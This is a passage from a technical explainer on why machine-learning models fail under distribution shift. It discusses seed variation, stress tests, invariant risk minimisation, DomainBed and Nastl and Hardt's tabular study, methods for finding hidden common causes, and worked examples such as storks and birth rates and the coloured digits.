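| 6 pm to midnight | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.73 |

Models scored between 34 and 38 on the unchanged records. With both changes, most models' scores fell by one to two points, and the gap between models grew by about half. Much of the gap comes from the cell types. Among models with the same cell type, overall performance differed only slightly between seeds, by at most 0.57 on unchanged records and 0.85 with both changes.

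The effect of the seed is clearer in individual predictions. D'Amour and colleagues altered early-morning records to look like afternoon ones, removing the extra tests, and ran them through two models that differed only in their seed. In the first model, 1,400 predictions changed from "at risk" to "not at risk" and 394 changed the other way. In the second, the counts were 1,206 and 764. Only 423 of the changes to "not at risk" and 103 of the changes to "at risk" occurred in both models. The changes affected about half a percent of the roughly 333,000 predictions in each model, but which patients they affected depended largely on the seed.

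Another model, trained without the recorded time of day, scored 36.8 on ordinary data. This was slightly above the original 15 models' range of 34.6 to 36.6, so the recorded time wasn't necessary for good performance. But a probe could still predict the time of day from this model's activations with 85% accuracy, because other entries in the records reveal it. Deleting an obvious shortcut from the data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stop using the same information.

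### What a passed stress test proves

A contrastive test can show that a model uses the wrong evidence. If shifting the time changes the prediction while everything else about the patient stays the same, the model was using the time or something tied to it. Passing the test doesn't prove that the model uses the right evidence, because testers try only the few changes they think of, far fewer than Richens and Everitt's theorem requires.

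Passing one stress test may also reveal little about whether a model will pass another. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 versions of BERT on judging whether one sentence follows from another, using a set of tests that altered the sentences, for example by adding spelling errors or irrelevant phrases. Scores on different tests were usually only weakly correlated, except when the tests were designed to measure nearly the same thing.

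Even agreement between seeds can be misleading. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) trained models on artificial images made of four tiles, which showed a handwritten digit, a house number, a vehicle and a piece of clothing. In training, any one tile was enough to determine the label. The paper then tested the models on images where only one tile still matched the label. With ordinary training, the best models reached 99.8% when that tile was the handwritten digit and 50%, or chance, when it was any of the others. All the models had learned the digit, the easiest cue. Retraining with new seeds would have suggested that the data determined the rule, although three other rules fitted equally well.

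Teney and colleagues found the alternatives by training several models together and penalising them for being sensitive to the same changes in an image. A second penalty kept the models from meeting this requirement through meaningless patterns of single pixels. After further training, one model in a set of eight reached 90.9% accuracy when only the house number was informative, close to the 92.4% of a model trained directly for that case.

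Teney and colleagues also tested the method on detecting tumours in microscope images of tissue from several hospitals. Ordinary training reached 68.4% accuracy at new hospitals, and the best model from their method reached 82.5%. However, identifying that model required labelled images from the new hospitals, and the best model for one group of hospitals was usually not the best for another. The researchers warn that a high score under one distribution shift may be accidental and doesn't guarantee reliability under others.

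Better-designed tests can reduce guesswork. When two candidate models agree on all observational data, researchers need to find a change on which they disagree. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest test that can decide between such models. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) starts from changes that have already appeared in a deployed model's inputs, reproduces them on older labelled data and measures how the model performs. This requires knowing what caused the change, because a fault in data processing and a real change in the population can look the same in the inputs. In the paper's experiments, separating the two causes generally improved the estimates of performance. The method catches changes that nobody anticipated, but only after they have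 begun.

### Predicting errors from a model's internal mechanisms

Another approach is to examine how a model computes its correct answers and check whether it uses the same computation on unfamiliar inputs. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests this approach mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with eight billion parameters.

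In one of their tasks, the model reads that William and Elizabeth were at school and that William gave a computer to someone, and must name the person mentioned only once. A simple solution is to note whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening list, then output the other name. To find this intermediate variable, the position of the repeated name, the researchers searched the model's activations for a set of directions along which copying activations from the model's run on one sentence into its run on another changes the answer exactly as the simple solution predicts.

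The main method, counterfactual simulation, then predicts whether the model will answer a new sentence correctly, for example one with Chinese names. It copies the position variable from the model's run on the new sentence into its runs on several familiar sentences that it had answered correctly. If the model then chooses the expected names in those runs, it probably computed the position properly, and the method predicts that its answer to the new sentence is right. The method doesn't require the correct answer to the new sentence or examples of the model's errors.

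Huang and colleagues compared this with two common alternatives. One uses the model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives to its own output, and the other uses a probe trained on the activations at the end of the prompt to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table shows results for one changed condition in each of their five tasks. The AUC is the chance that a method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, and the confidence column shows the best of four versions.

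| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | AUC, confidence | AUC, probe | AUC, counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the unrepeated name; names in another language | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Check whether a price is in a range; new currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Recall facts about cities; new examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
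| Answer multiple-choice exam questions; new option symbols | 65% → 60% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Refuse when a prompt mentions Harry Potter; longer prompts | 97% → 96% | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method under eight of the ten changes tested, and the table includes both exceptions. The probe's results on the price task show why testing under changed conditions matters. Its AUC fell from 0.96 on familiar prompts to 0.63 with the new currency format, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. The probe had probably learned some feature that accompanied correct answers in the familiar prompts but did not help produce them.

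The method works only as well as the researchers understand the task. For the exam questions, which cover subjects from law to algebra, they knew only how the model selects an option, and counterfactual simulation did no better than the alternatives when the option symbols were new. The method also assumes that the relevant variable lies along linear directions, and each prediction requires several extra runs of the model. The tests changed only details irrelevant to the answer, such as wording or currency, so they don't show whether the method would work when the correct rule itself changes. They also don't show whether it would work on much larger models.

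The method reduces the need to foresee every change because it checks each new input as it arrives. But it can miss errors when a model computes the intermediate variable correctly and then makes a mistake in a later step. Huang and colleagues found that some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was right.

### When a better score comes from a better seed

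*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a language model to transcribe speech, using six seeds. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from LibriSpeech, the collection used for training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. Choosing the model with the lowest error on LibriSpeech would have selected the one with the highest error on Common Voice.

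Large differences can also appear without such an obvious change of data. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can improve small language models, repeated each training recipe with three seeds. Most standard deviations across seeds were between one and three points. On programming problems, models trained by an agent based on Claude Opus 5 averaged 70.5 points, against 63.9 for those trained by an agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the latter had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, so three runs are too few to show which recipe was better.

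Researchers often report only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variation between training runs was about twice as large. Its earlier rankings of training recipes had relied on differences smaller than those that came from rerunning one recipe with a new seed.

Some measures vary less. *Statistical Properties of the King Wen Sequence* (2026) trained 30 copies of a very small language model and found that their generated text was similar on all 12 measures. Their ordinary test losses still varied enough that two apparent improvements from new training methods fell within the range. The paper did not test the copies under a distribution shift, where the other studies found the largest differences.

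Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, calculated what this implies for comparisons of medical image models. They took a standard formula for the uncertainty in the difference between two methods' scores and added a term for each method's variation between seeds:

SE² = SE²(test set) + δ²(A) + δ²(B).

A larger test set shrinks the first term but not the other two. If each method's score has a standard deviation of one percentage point between seeds, a typical value in the studies they reviewed, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points even with an unlimited test set. If one method then leads by one point after a single training run of each, there is still about a 24% chance that the other is better on average. The lead must be at least 2.3 points to bring that chance below 5%. Sanchez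 and colleagues found that with test sets of realistic size the lead must exceed 3 points, and that for classification with fewer than 300 test cases even 6 points may not be enough.

These thresholds are rough. The estimates of seed variation came from small medical datasets and ranged from 0.2 to 2.4 points. Sanchez and colleagues expect less overall variation on large test sets, though it may remain high within groups of patients.

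The most direct remedy is to train each method several times. With five seeds per method, the minimum lead under the same formula falls from 2.3 points to about one. A hospital choosing between two finished models will use those particular models, not the average product of each method, so it needs to stress-test the exact versions it would install and test again if the developer retrains them.

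## Training for relations that hold everywhere

Stress tests can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut. Methods for invariant prediction aim to train a model that doesn't, by using the differences between training environments, which ERM ignores. They search for relations between the inputs and the target that stay the same in every training environment, on the assumption that these relations will also hold in new ones.

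### Invariant causal prediction

Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen developed this idea in 2016 as invariant causal prediction. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski describe its main assumption in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). Interventions may change other variables between environments, but the mechanism that produces the target Y from its direct causes stays fixed. P(Y | direct causes) is then the same in all environments, while the relation between Y and any other variable may change.

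The two stork countries fit this description. An analyst with records of storks, birth rates and region type from both countries could see that only the relation between birth rates and region type was stable. Without records of region type, the analyst would find no stable relation.

The original method tries subsets of the recorded variables. For each subset, it fits a regression in every environment and checks whether the errors have the same distribution in all of them. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that the method assumes linear relations and that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of variables. They add that it needs variables that can sensibly be causes, which the pixels of an image are not.

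Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1.

σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table shows the weight a linear regression gives each variable when predicting Y.

| Variables used | σ² = 10 | σ² = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 |
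| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 |

The regression on both variables has the lowest error in each environment, but it relies mostly on X₂, which is an effect of the target. If somebody sets X₂ to a million, its predictions become absurd, while the regression on X₁ works as before. Yet the original method would reject X₁ here because the errors are larger in the second environment, even though the weight on X₁ is the same in both.

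### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) to avoid these limits. Instead of choosing among recorded variables, IRM learns a representation Φ, which computes new features from the raw input. A classifier w turns those features into a prediction. IRM requires one and the same w to be the best possible classifier in every training environment:

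minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w minimises Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for every environment e.

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w∘Φ means w applied to the output of Φ. If Φ included the background of an animal photograph, the best w would differ between a country where cows stand on grass 80% of the time and one where they do so 90% of the time. The same w must be best in both, so Φ has to leave the background out.

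This problem is hard to solve directly because every condition contains a separate minimisation. The practical version lets Φ output the prediction itself, fixes w at the number 1 and minimises

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The derivative in the second term shows whether the loss in environment e would fall if all predictions were scaled slightly up or down. It is zero when no such change would help. Squaring the derivative prevents a positive value in one environment from cancelling a negative value in another. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

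### The coloured digits

The best-known test of IRM uses handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape matched its label 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green, and the colour matched the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment.

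In the pooled training data, colour agrees with the label 85% of the time, more often than shape does. Using both is no more accurate than using colour alone, because colour is right 65% of the time on the roughly one third of images where the two disagree. The most accurate rule for the pooled data is therefore to always follow colour, which is right 85% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test.

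*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows how the penalty changes this in a simplified version. The label, shape and colour are each +1 or −1, and the loss is half the squared error. If a predictor outputs *a* times the colour, the derivative in the penalty is *a*² − *ac*, where *c* is the average product of colour and label. This average is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other.

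If the predictor uses colour alone, ERM chooses a = 0.7. The derivatives are then −0.07 and +0.07, which cancel in the pooled data but not in the penalty. Both are zero only when a = 0, which means the predictor ignores colour. For shape, the average product is 0.5 in both environments, so a = 0.5 makes the penalty zero. With a large enough λ, the best predictor uses shape.

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the images and averaged the accuracies over ten runs.

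| | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM lost about 17 points of accuracy in training and gained about 50 in the test. Its test accuracy was within about six points of that of the network that received no colour information, although colour was not specified as the problem when IRM was trained.

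Kamath and colleagues note that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings, such as λ, partly by its accuracy in the test environment but set ERM's arbitrarily, which favoured IRM. With random settings for both, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the IRM network that best met IRM's own objective in training did notably worse in the test than a predictor that always outputs zero. The method could find the right rule here, but the training data didn't show which settings would find it.

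### Too few environments

IRM can also select the wrong predictor even with the right settings and unlimited data. Rosenfeld and colleagues analyse a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label, while the relation of others, the environmental features, varies across environments. All the features are normally distributed given the label, and the input is a linear mixture of them. Apart from unusual coincidences, IRM finds the best invariant predictor in this model if and only if there are more training environments than environmental features.

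For example, suppose X-rays of patients with a disease tend to be brighter and sharper, for reasons unrelated to the patients' lungs. Brightness is the stronger sign at one hospital, and sharpness is stronger by the same margin at another. If the two features vary equally around their averages, their sum is an equally good sign at both hospitals. The same classifier based on the sum is then best at both, so the sum meets IRM's condition, and using it lowers the loss. Data from a third hospital, where both signs were weak, would rule the sum out.

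The coloured digits are an easy case because they have one environmental feature and two training environments. Real images may have hundreds of such features, and datasets rarely come from hundreds of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that with too few environments, a predictor that uses only environmental features can meet IRM's condition and make fewer training errors than the best invariant predictor, if those features are informative enough.

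More training environments may not be enough if the input is a nonlinear function of the features. For this case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs close to those of a training environment, and the same features as ERM on all other inputs. When there are many environmental features, almost all training inputs fall in the first group, so the penalty is close to zero and the predictor looks invariant. In a test environment far enough from all the training environments, it makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly every input. If the environmental correlations are also strongly reversed there, it is wrong more than 97% of the time.

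This proves that IRM's objective can't rule out such a predictor, but it doesn't show that training would find it. The construction also requires test inputs that look unlike those in training. In the coloured digits, by contrast, every test image is a red or green digit like those in training, and only the proportions have changed. Kamath and colleagues cite other work arguing that IRM has an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap in this way.

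Kamath and colleagues found a further problem in the practical penalty, which checks only whether rescaling all predictions would help. They changed the simplified digits so that shape agreed with the label 90% of the time, while colour agreed 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In a test environment where colour agreed only 10% of the time, the truly invariant predictor had a loss of 0.18, ERM 0.28, and the predictor that best satisfied the practical penalty 0.38. That last predictor was too confident when shape and colour agreed and not confident enough when they disagreed. These two errors balanced in both training environments, so no rescaling could reduce the loss there.

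All three predictors still chose the label by shape, so they differed only in confidence. More training environments would not have helped as long as colour agreed with the label more than 72% of the time in each. When the researchers trained real networks on images with these percentages, IRM and ERM did about equally well in the test.

### A stronger baseline

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether such methods help on a wider range of images. Both researchers had worked on the original IRM paper. Their testbed, DomainBed, used seven datasets to compare ERM with eight methods designed for new environments. One dataset contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and another contains photographs of wild animals at different locations. They hid each environment in turn, trained on the others and tested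 on the hidden one. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

The comparison also covered three ways of choosing a method's settings. The first picks the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments. The second leaves out one training environment at a time and picks the settings that work best on the omitted environments. The third picks settings by accuracy in the test environment, which isn't possible in practice but shows what a method could achieve. The table lists average accuracies for ERM, IRM and group-robust training, a method that gives more weight to environments with larger errors.

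| Settings chosen by accuracy on | Data | ERM | IRM | Group-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | Coloured digits | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| | All seven datasets | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
| Left-out training environments | Coloured digits | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| | All seven datasets | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Test environment | Coloured digits | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 |
| | All seven datasets | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

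The digit scores are averages over three choices of hidden environment, so they aren't comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% in the original experiment. No method in DomainBed beat ERM's average by more than one point under the same selection rule. ERM also beat the best published results on the four datasets where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared them, including 85.7% against 84.5% on the photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They suspect that ERM did so well because they used a larger network, careful tuning and randomly altered training images, and note that other methods might gain from the same techniques. Some of the earlier methods' apparent advantage therefore came from comparing them with weak versions of ERM.

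IRM had a large lead only on the coloured digits, and only when its settings were chosen in the test environment. The coloured digits were also the only dataset in which the relation between images and labels changed by design. In the others, the environment mainly changed how the images looked. DomainBed is good evidence that IRM doesn't help with changes of style or location, but weaker evidence about correlations that reverse. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves questioned whether these were the right datasets.

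### Using group labels

If developers know which attribute is misleading, they can label it and use the labels in training. Group-robust training, or group DRO, divides the data into groups and minimises the loss of the worst one:

minimise over f the largest R_g(f) among the groups g.

How well group-robust training works depends on the choice of groups. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under standard conditions, minimising the worst environment's error amounts to minimising a weighted average of the environments' errors. On the coloured digits, colour matches the label between 80% and 90% of the time under every such average, so it still predicts the label better than shape does. This helps explain why group-robust training did little better than ERM in DomainBed, where the groups were environments.

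*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, a 2026 paper on image classifiers, instead defines each group as a combination of a label and a context. For photographs of birds, the groups are waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, land birds on water and land birds on land. For the digits, they would be the four combinations of label and colour. A rule based on colour is right for every image in two of these groups and wrong for every image in the other two. A rule based on shape is right 75% of the time in all four, and no rule can do better on its worst group.

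Last-layer retraining uses group labels after ordinary training. Developers keep the network's learned features and fit a new final layer on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2022 that this matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard tests of spurious correlation. The method can't help if the network never learned the useful feature.

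### Sixteen tasks with real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) directly tested the idea behind invariant causal prediction. They used 16 tasks, such as predicting income, voting, hospital deaths or diabetes from tables of records about people. Each dataset divided naturally into groups or places, called domains, so they could train models in some and test them in others.

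The researchers sorted each task's features by their relation to the target, based on published research and expert advice. For diabetes, they counted education, past smoking, sex and marital status as causes. They called weight, diet and exercise "arguably causal", because these affect the risk of diabetes but people may also change them after a diagnosis. They counted high blood pressure, high cholesterol and heart disease among the effects. They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, 42,000 models in total for the main results.

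In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature had the best accuracy in both familiar and new domains, within the margin of error. Models restricted to strictly causal features were a weak comparison. The researchers counted only 5 of the 7,491 features for predicting a patient's stay in intensive care as causal, and in seven tasks the models with causal features did little more than predict the more common label. The arguably causal features, which included 1,445 of the intensive-care features, are a fairer test. Models restricted to them still did no better than models with all features, and in 15 tasks both lost about the same amount of accuracy in new domains.

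Five tasks had features that were clearly effects of the target. Models trained on these features alone did no better than a constant guess in familiar domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in new domains. But adding these features to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks.

The researchers also tested methods that search for causal structure automatically. IRM and four related methods could run on eight tasks, and none improved on standard models that used the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction was tried on six tasks and identified any causes in only one.

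Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features for each task, in case they had misclassified some features. A few subsets clearly beat the full set, all in the task of predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly. Each of these subsets left out the skill the question tests, such as rounding. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this one exception doesn't support causal selection either.

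### Why effects and proxies can help

These results don't contradict causal theory, as Nastl and Hardt stress. The theory says that the causal predictor minimises the worst-case loss

max over Q of E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))],

where Q ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features can produce, however extreme. It assumes that the features include all direct causes of Y and that the mechanism producing Y doesn't change. A predictor with the best worst case may do worse than others in ordinary cases.

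With the coloured digits, a rule based on shape beats one based on colour only after a large enough shift. The shape rule is right 75% of the time in every environment, so the colour rule is more accurate wherever colour agrees with the label more than 75% of the time. If agreement falls from 85% in training to 80% in the test, colour is still the better choice. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt likewise found that causal features gave the best accuracy in new domains only after a strong shift.

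Datasets also rarely contain every cause. Suppose the stork records leave out the kind of region but include the number of tractors. Tractors don't affect birth rates, but if nearly all rural regions have many and urban regions have few, their number indicates the kind of region, which is the hidden cause. A forecast based on tractors would then work in both countries, but a model limited to direct causes couldn't use them. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025), which presents a model that uses only causal inputs, acknowledges that other variables may carry information that the causal ones miss.

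An effect of the target can also predict it reliably. If diabetes raises blood pressure in much the same way in every group of people, high blood pressure is useful evidence of diabetes in all of them. Doctors usually diagnose diseases from their effects. Such evidence becomes misleading only when something else changes the effect, for example when one group takes more medicine for blood pressure.

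Causal relations may also vary. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seem to have improved learning in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. If the mechanism that produces the target differs between places, a model that predicts from all the causes can still fail.

Nastl and Hardt suggest a further explanation. They argue that if the domains are reweighted versions of one another, the best classifier in one is also the best in the others. This is true when the weights depend only on the features, as in a covariate shift, but not when they depend on a hidden cause. For example, the second stork country is a reweighted version of the first, but the best guess for a region with storks changes from a high birth rate to a low one.

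Reddy and colleagues examined whether ordinary models do well on tabular data because most of the features are causes of the target. In simulations with 50 features, they varied the proportion of causes to effects. Ordinary models remained competitive when many features were effects, although no method was best everywhere. The prevalence of causes among the features is therefore not enough to explain why ordinary models do well.

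### Can the benchmarks detect spurious correlation?

Defenders of invariant methods reply that many benchmarks can't test whether these methods do what they are meant to do, which is to keep models from relying on spurious correlations. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate in familiar environments are also more accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. This pattern would be unexpected if relying on a spurious correlation raised accuracy in familiar environments and lowered it in new ones.

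Suppose that several models each classify a different share of the digit images by colour and the rest by shape. As the share classified by colour rises from 0% to 100%, training accuracy rises from 75% to 85%. Test accuracy rises from 75% to 80% if colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in the test, but falls from 75% to 10% if colour agrees 10% of the time. Only a benchmark like the second test would penalise reliance on colour.

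Results depend on the training environments as much as on the test. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth environment to the coloured digits. The methods still did far worse in their worst environment than in a typical one when colour usually agreed with the label in the added environment, but most of that gap disappeared when colour usually disagreed. If colour agrees with the label 90%, 80% and 20% of the time in three training environments, it agrees 63% of the time on average. Shape then predicts the label better than colour does, so using shape lowers ERM's training error even without a special penalty.

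Some experiments do show accuracy moving in opposite directions. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) strengthened the link between vehicle colour and type in the training images. Accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2% on test images with the same bias and fell by 21% on unbiased ones. The pneumonia networks behaved similarly when Zech and colleagues made the disease rates at the two training hospitals more unequal. In both cases, however, the researchers strengthened the correlation themselves.

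Examples from natural data are less dramatic. *A Recipe for Causal Graph Regression* (2025) predicts properties of chemical reactions. In one comparison, a standard method had a lower error than the paper's causal method on familiar reactions, 4.10 against 4.41, but a higher error on unfamiliar ones, 5.74 against 5.53. The causal method's advantage on unfamiliar reactions was small.

The reply is right that accuracy on the line makes a benchmark a poor test of reliance on spurious correlations, and this limits what DomainBed and the 16 tasks can show about sudden reversals. But the reply doesn't show that reversals are common in practice, and Nastl and Hardt chose ordinary data about health, work and education. A developer who expects changes like those in these datasets has good reason to use all the features. Nastl and Hardt say that proponents of causal methods need to provide real datasets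 on which the methods succeed. The two candidates they suggest are predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's record system.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly tried to establish which methods suit which kinds of shift. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that methods using environments or groups work best when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly, as with coloured digits or birds and backgrounds, and are less suited to the subtle, complicated shifts in collections like DomainBed. Even in the easy case, its experiments show only a small advantage for IRM over ERM. On one version of the coloured digits with 500 training examples, ERM reached 69%, IRM 72% and a colour-blind model 82%. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 90%, 91% and 93%.

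Larger gains are possible with information about the environment where the model will be used. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses a small number of unlabelled images from that environment and reports improvements over ERM of 38.9% on birds and backgrounds and 49.5% on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but only 6.6% on coloured digits. Several older methods did worse than ERM on these tests. The experiments deliberately combined strong spurious correlations with very little data from the new environment, so the gains may be smaller under milder shifts.

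Causal knowledge may also be more useful for guiding the choice of features than for strictly limiting them to causes. *CAFE* (2026) uses an estimated causal graph to guide the construction of new features, without requiring every feature to be a cause. On US survey data, it kept 91% to 95% of its performance when the test data came from Texas or Ohio instead of California, or from 2018 instead of 2014. In two of these three shifts, a competing method guided by correlations did worse than the unmodified features. This is compatible with Nastl and Hardt's results, because they tested models without access to non-causal features.

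In another approach, the developer specifies which mechanisms could change in the new environment. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) marks these mechanisms on a causal graph, then searches for the predictor with the best worst-case performance under those changes. For the coloured digits, the graph would mark the mechanism that produces colour. The method can use a wider range of assumptions than IRM or group-robust training, but its guarantee depends on the developer marking the right mechanisms.

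Developers can also break a known correlation in the data. The 2026 paper on generative randomisation cuts each object out of its photograph and uses an image generator to place it against four new backgrounds. The background then no longer depends on the object, much as the shopkeeper's coin toss decided who wore shorts. Using the background therefore helps a model less during ordinary training, provided the generator doesn't introduce new clues.

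These remedies are harder to apply to large models that answer many kinds of question, because nobody has a list of the correlations they have learned. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected image questions on which models that process images and text made mistakes attributable to spurious correlations. The best model tested answered 37.9% correctly. The paper notes that earlier remedies, including group-robust training and last-layer retraining, typically require developers to know the misleading attribute in advance. IRM doesn't require this, but it needs training data divided into environments where the attribute's relation to the answer varies. Text and images collected from the internet rarely come labelled by environment.

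## Recovering hidden causes from raw measurements

Some methods try to reconstruct the hidden causes behind unstable correlations, which invariant prediction does not do. The simplest look for signs of a hidden cause among recorded variables. More ambitious ones start from raw measurements, such as the pixels of an image, and try to compute the factors that produced them.

### Detecting a hidden common cause

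Stork and birth counts alone fit several causal graphs, but two more variables can narrow the choice. Suppose that some regions put up nesting platforms for storks (W) and some pay families a child benefit (V). As before, X is whether a region has storks and Y is whether it has a high birth rate. The true graph is

W → X ← U → Y ← V,

where U, the kind of region, is missing from the records. With enough regions, the records would show that platforms go with storks, benefits go with births, and storks go with births. They would also show three independences: W from Y, V from X, and W from V.

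If storks influenced births, anything associated with storks would also be associated with births. Platforms are associated with storks but not with births, so storks don't influence births. Benefits are associated with births but not with storks, so births don't influence storks. Platforms and benefits are independent of each other, so a link between them can't explain why storks and births are associated. Storks and births must therefore share a cause. Platforms are independent of births, and benefits are independent of storks, so neither can be that cause, and it must be an unrecorded variable.

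Suppose platforms raise the share of regions with storks from 40% to 60%. In the original country, 60% of regions with storks and 30% of those without have high birth rates. If storks caused this difference, 48% of regions with platforms and 42% of those without would have high birth rates. If the kind of region caused it, 45% of both groups would.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Dependent variables are causally connected, either because one influences the other or because they share a cause.
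- Causal influences don't cancel exactly. If storks raised birth rates and the cost of the platforms lowered them by the same amount, W and Y would be independent even though X influenced Y. The usual name for this assumption is faithfulness.
- The graph has no cycles.
- The choice of regions didn't create the dependence. Two unrelated hidden causes, one of storks and one of births, could be correlated among the regions that agreed to take part in a survey.
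- The data are sufficient to tell independence from weak dependence. Reliably detecting the difference between 48% and 42% would take about 2,000 regions. A researcher with 100 would probably miss it and might wrongly conclude that storks had no influence.

Even when all of these hold, we can conclude from the records only that a hidden common cause exists, not what it is, how many values it has or whether there are several.

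The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm, by Peter Spirtes and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to larger sets of variables and can mark a pair as sharing a hidden cause. The number of independence tests it needs can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

Some newer methods replace the tests with a neural network. *CauScale* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained one on simulated datasets with known causal graphs. Given a new dataset, the network returns a probability for each possible arrow, which takes less than a tenth of a second for 100 variables. On data with 100 variables, 400 arrows and linear relations, its mean average precision was 99.6%, where 100% means that every true arrow got a higher probability than every false one.

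The method assumes that no hidden common causes exist. To test how it performs when they do, Peng and colleagues removed from the test data the variables with the most outgoing arrows. The score for linear relations stayed above 97% with up to eight of the 100 variables hidden. It fell substantially with 64 hidden, which they attribute to the loss of much of the causal structure.

This shows that the network tolerates a few hidden causes, but not that it detects them. For each pair of variables, it can output only "no arrow" or an arrow in one direction or the other. For storks and births, the correct output would be "no arrow", which would not indicate that a variable was missing. The network is also a learned predictor, and its score fell to 84.4% and 50.3% on two kinds of nonlinear relation absent from its training data. Peng and colleagues leave tests on real observational data to future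 work.

*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) offers a harder test using two physical systems, a computer-controlled wind tunnel and light tunnel, whose causal relations the researchers checked by experiment. The wind tunnel has fans and several barometers. Outside air pressure affects all the barometers, so it is a hidden common cause of their readings. When the researchers gave a standard causal discovery method time-series data from this tunnel, it identified which variables cause which about as well as random guessing, although the data were of the kind it was designed for.

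### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Since single pixels aren't meaningful causes, researchers who work with images assume that hidden factors z = (z₁, …, z_d) produce the observation x through a mixing function g:

x = g(z).

Causal representation learning tries to recover the factors, and the causal relations between them, from x. (Some researchers, such as Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, also use the name for methods that look for invariance across environments.)

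Even when the factors are independent of one another, unlabelled images don't identify them. Suppose that a camera photographs a lamp whose brightness z₁ and height z₂ vary independently. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new numbers by rotating the axes 45 degrees:

a = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

b = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The variables a and b are also independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Since z₁ = (a − b)/√2 and z₂ = (a + b)/√2, a different mixing function can produce every photograph from a and b. Both descriptions give exactly the same distribution of photographs, so taking more photographs can't show which is right.

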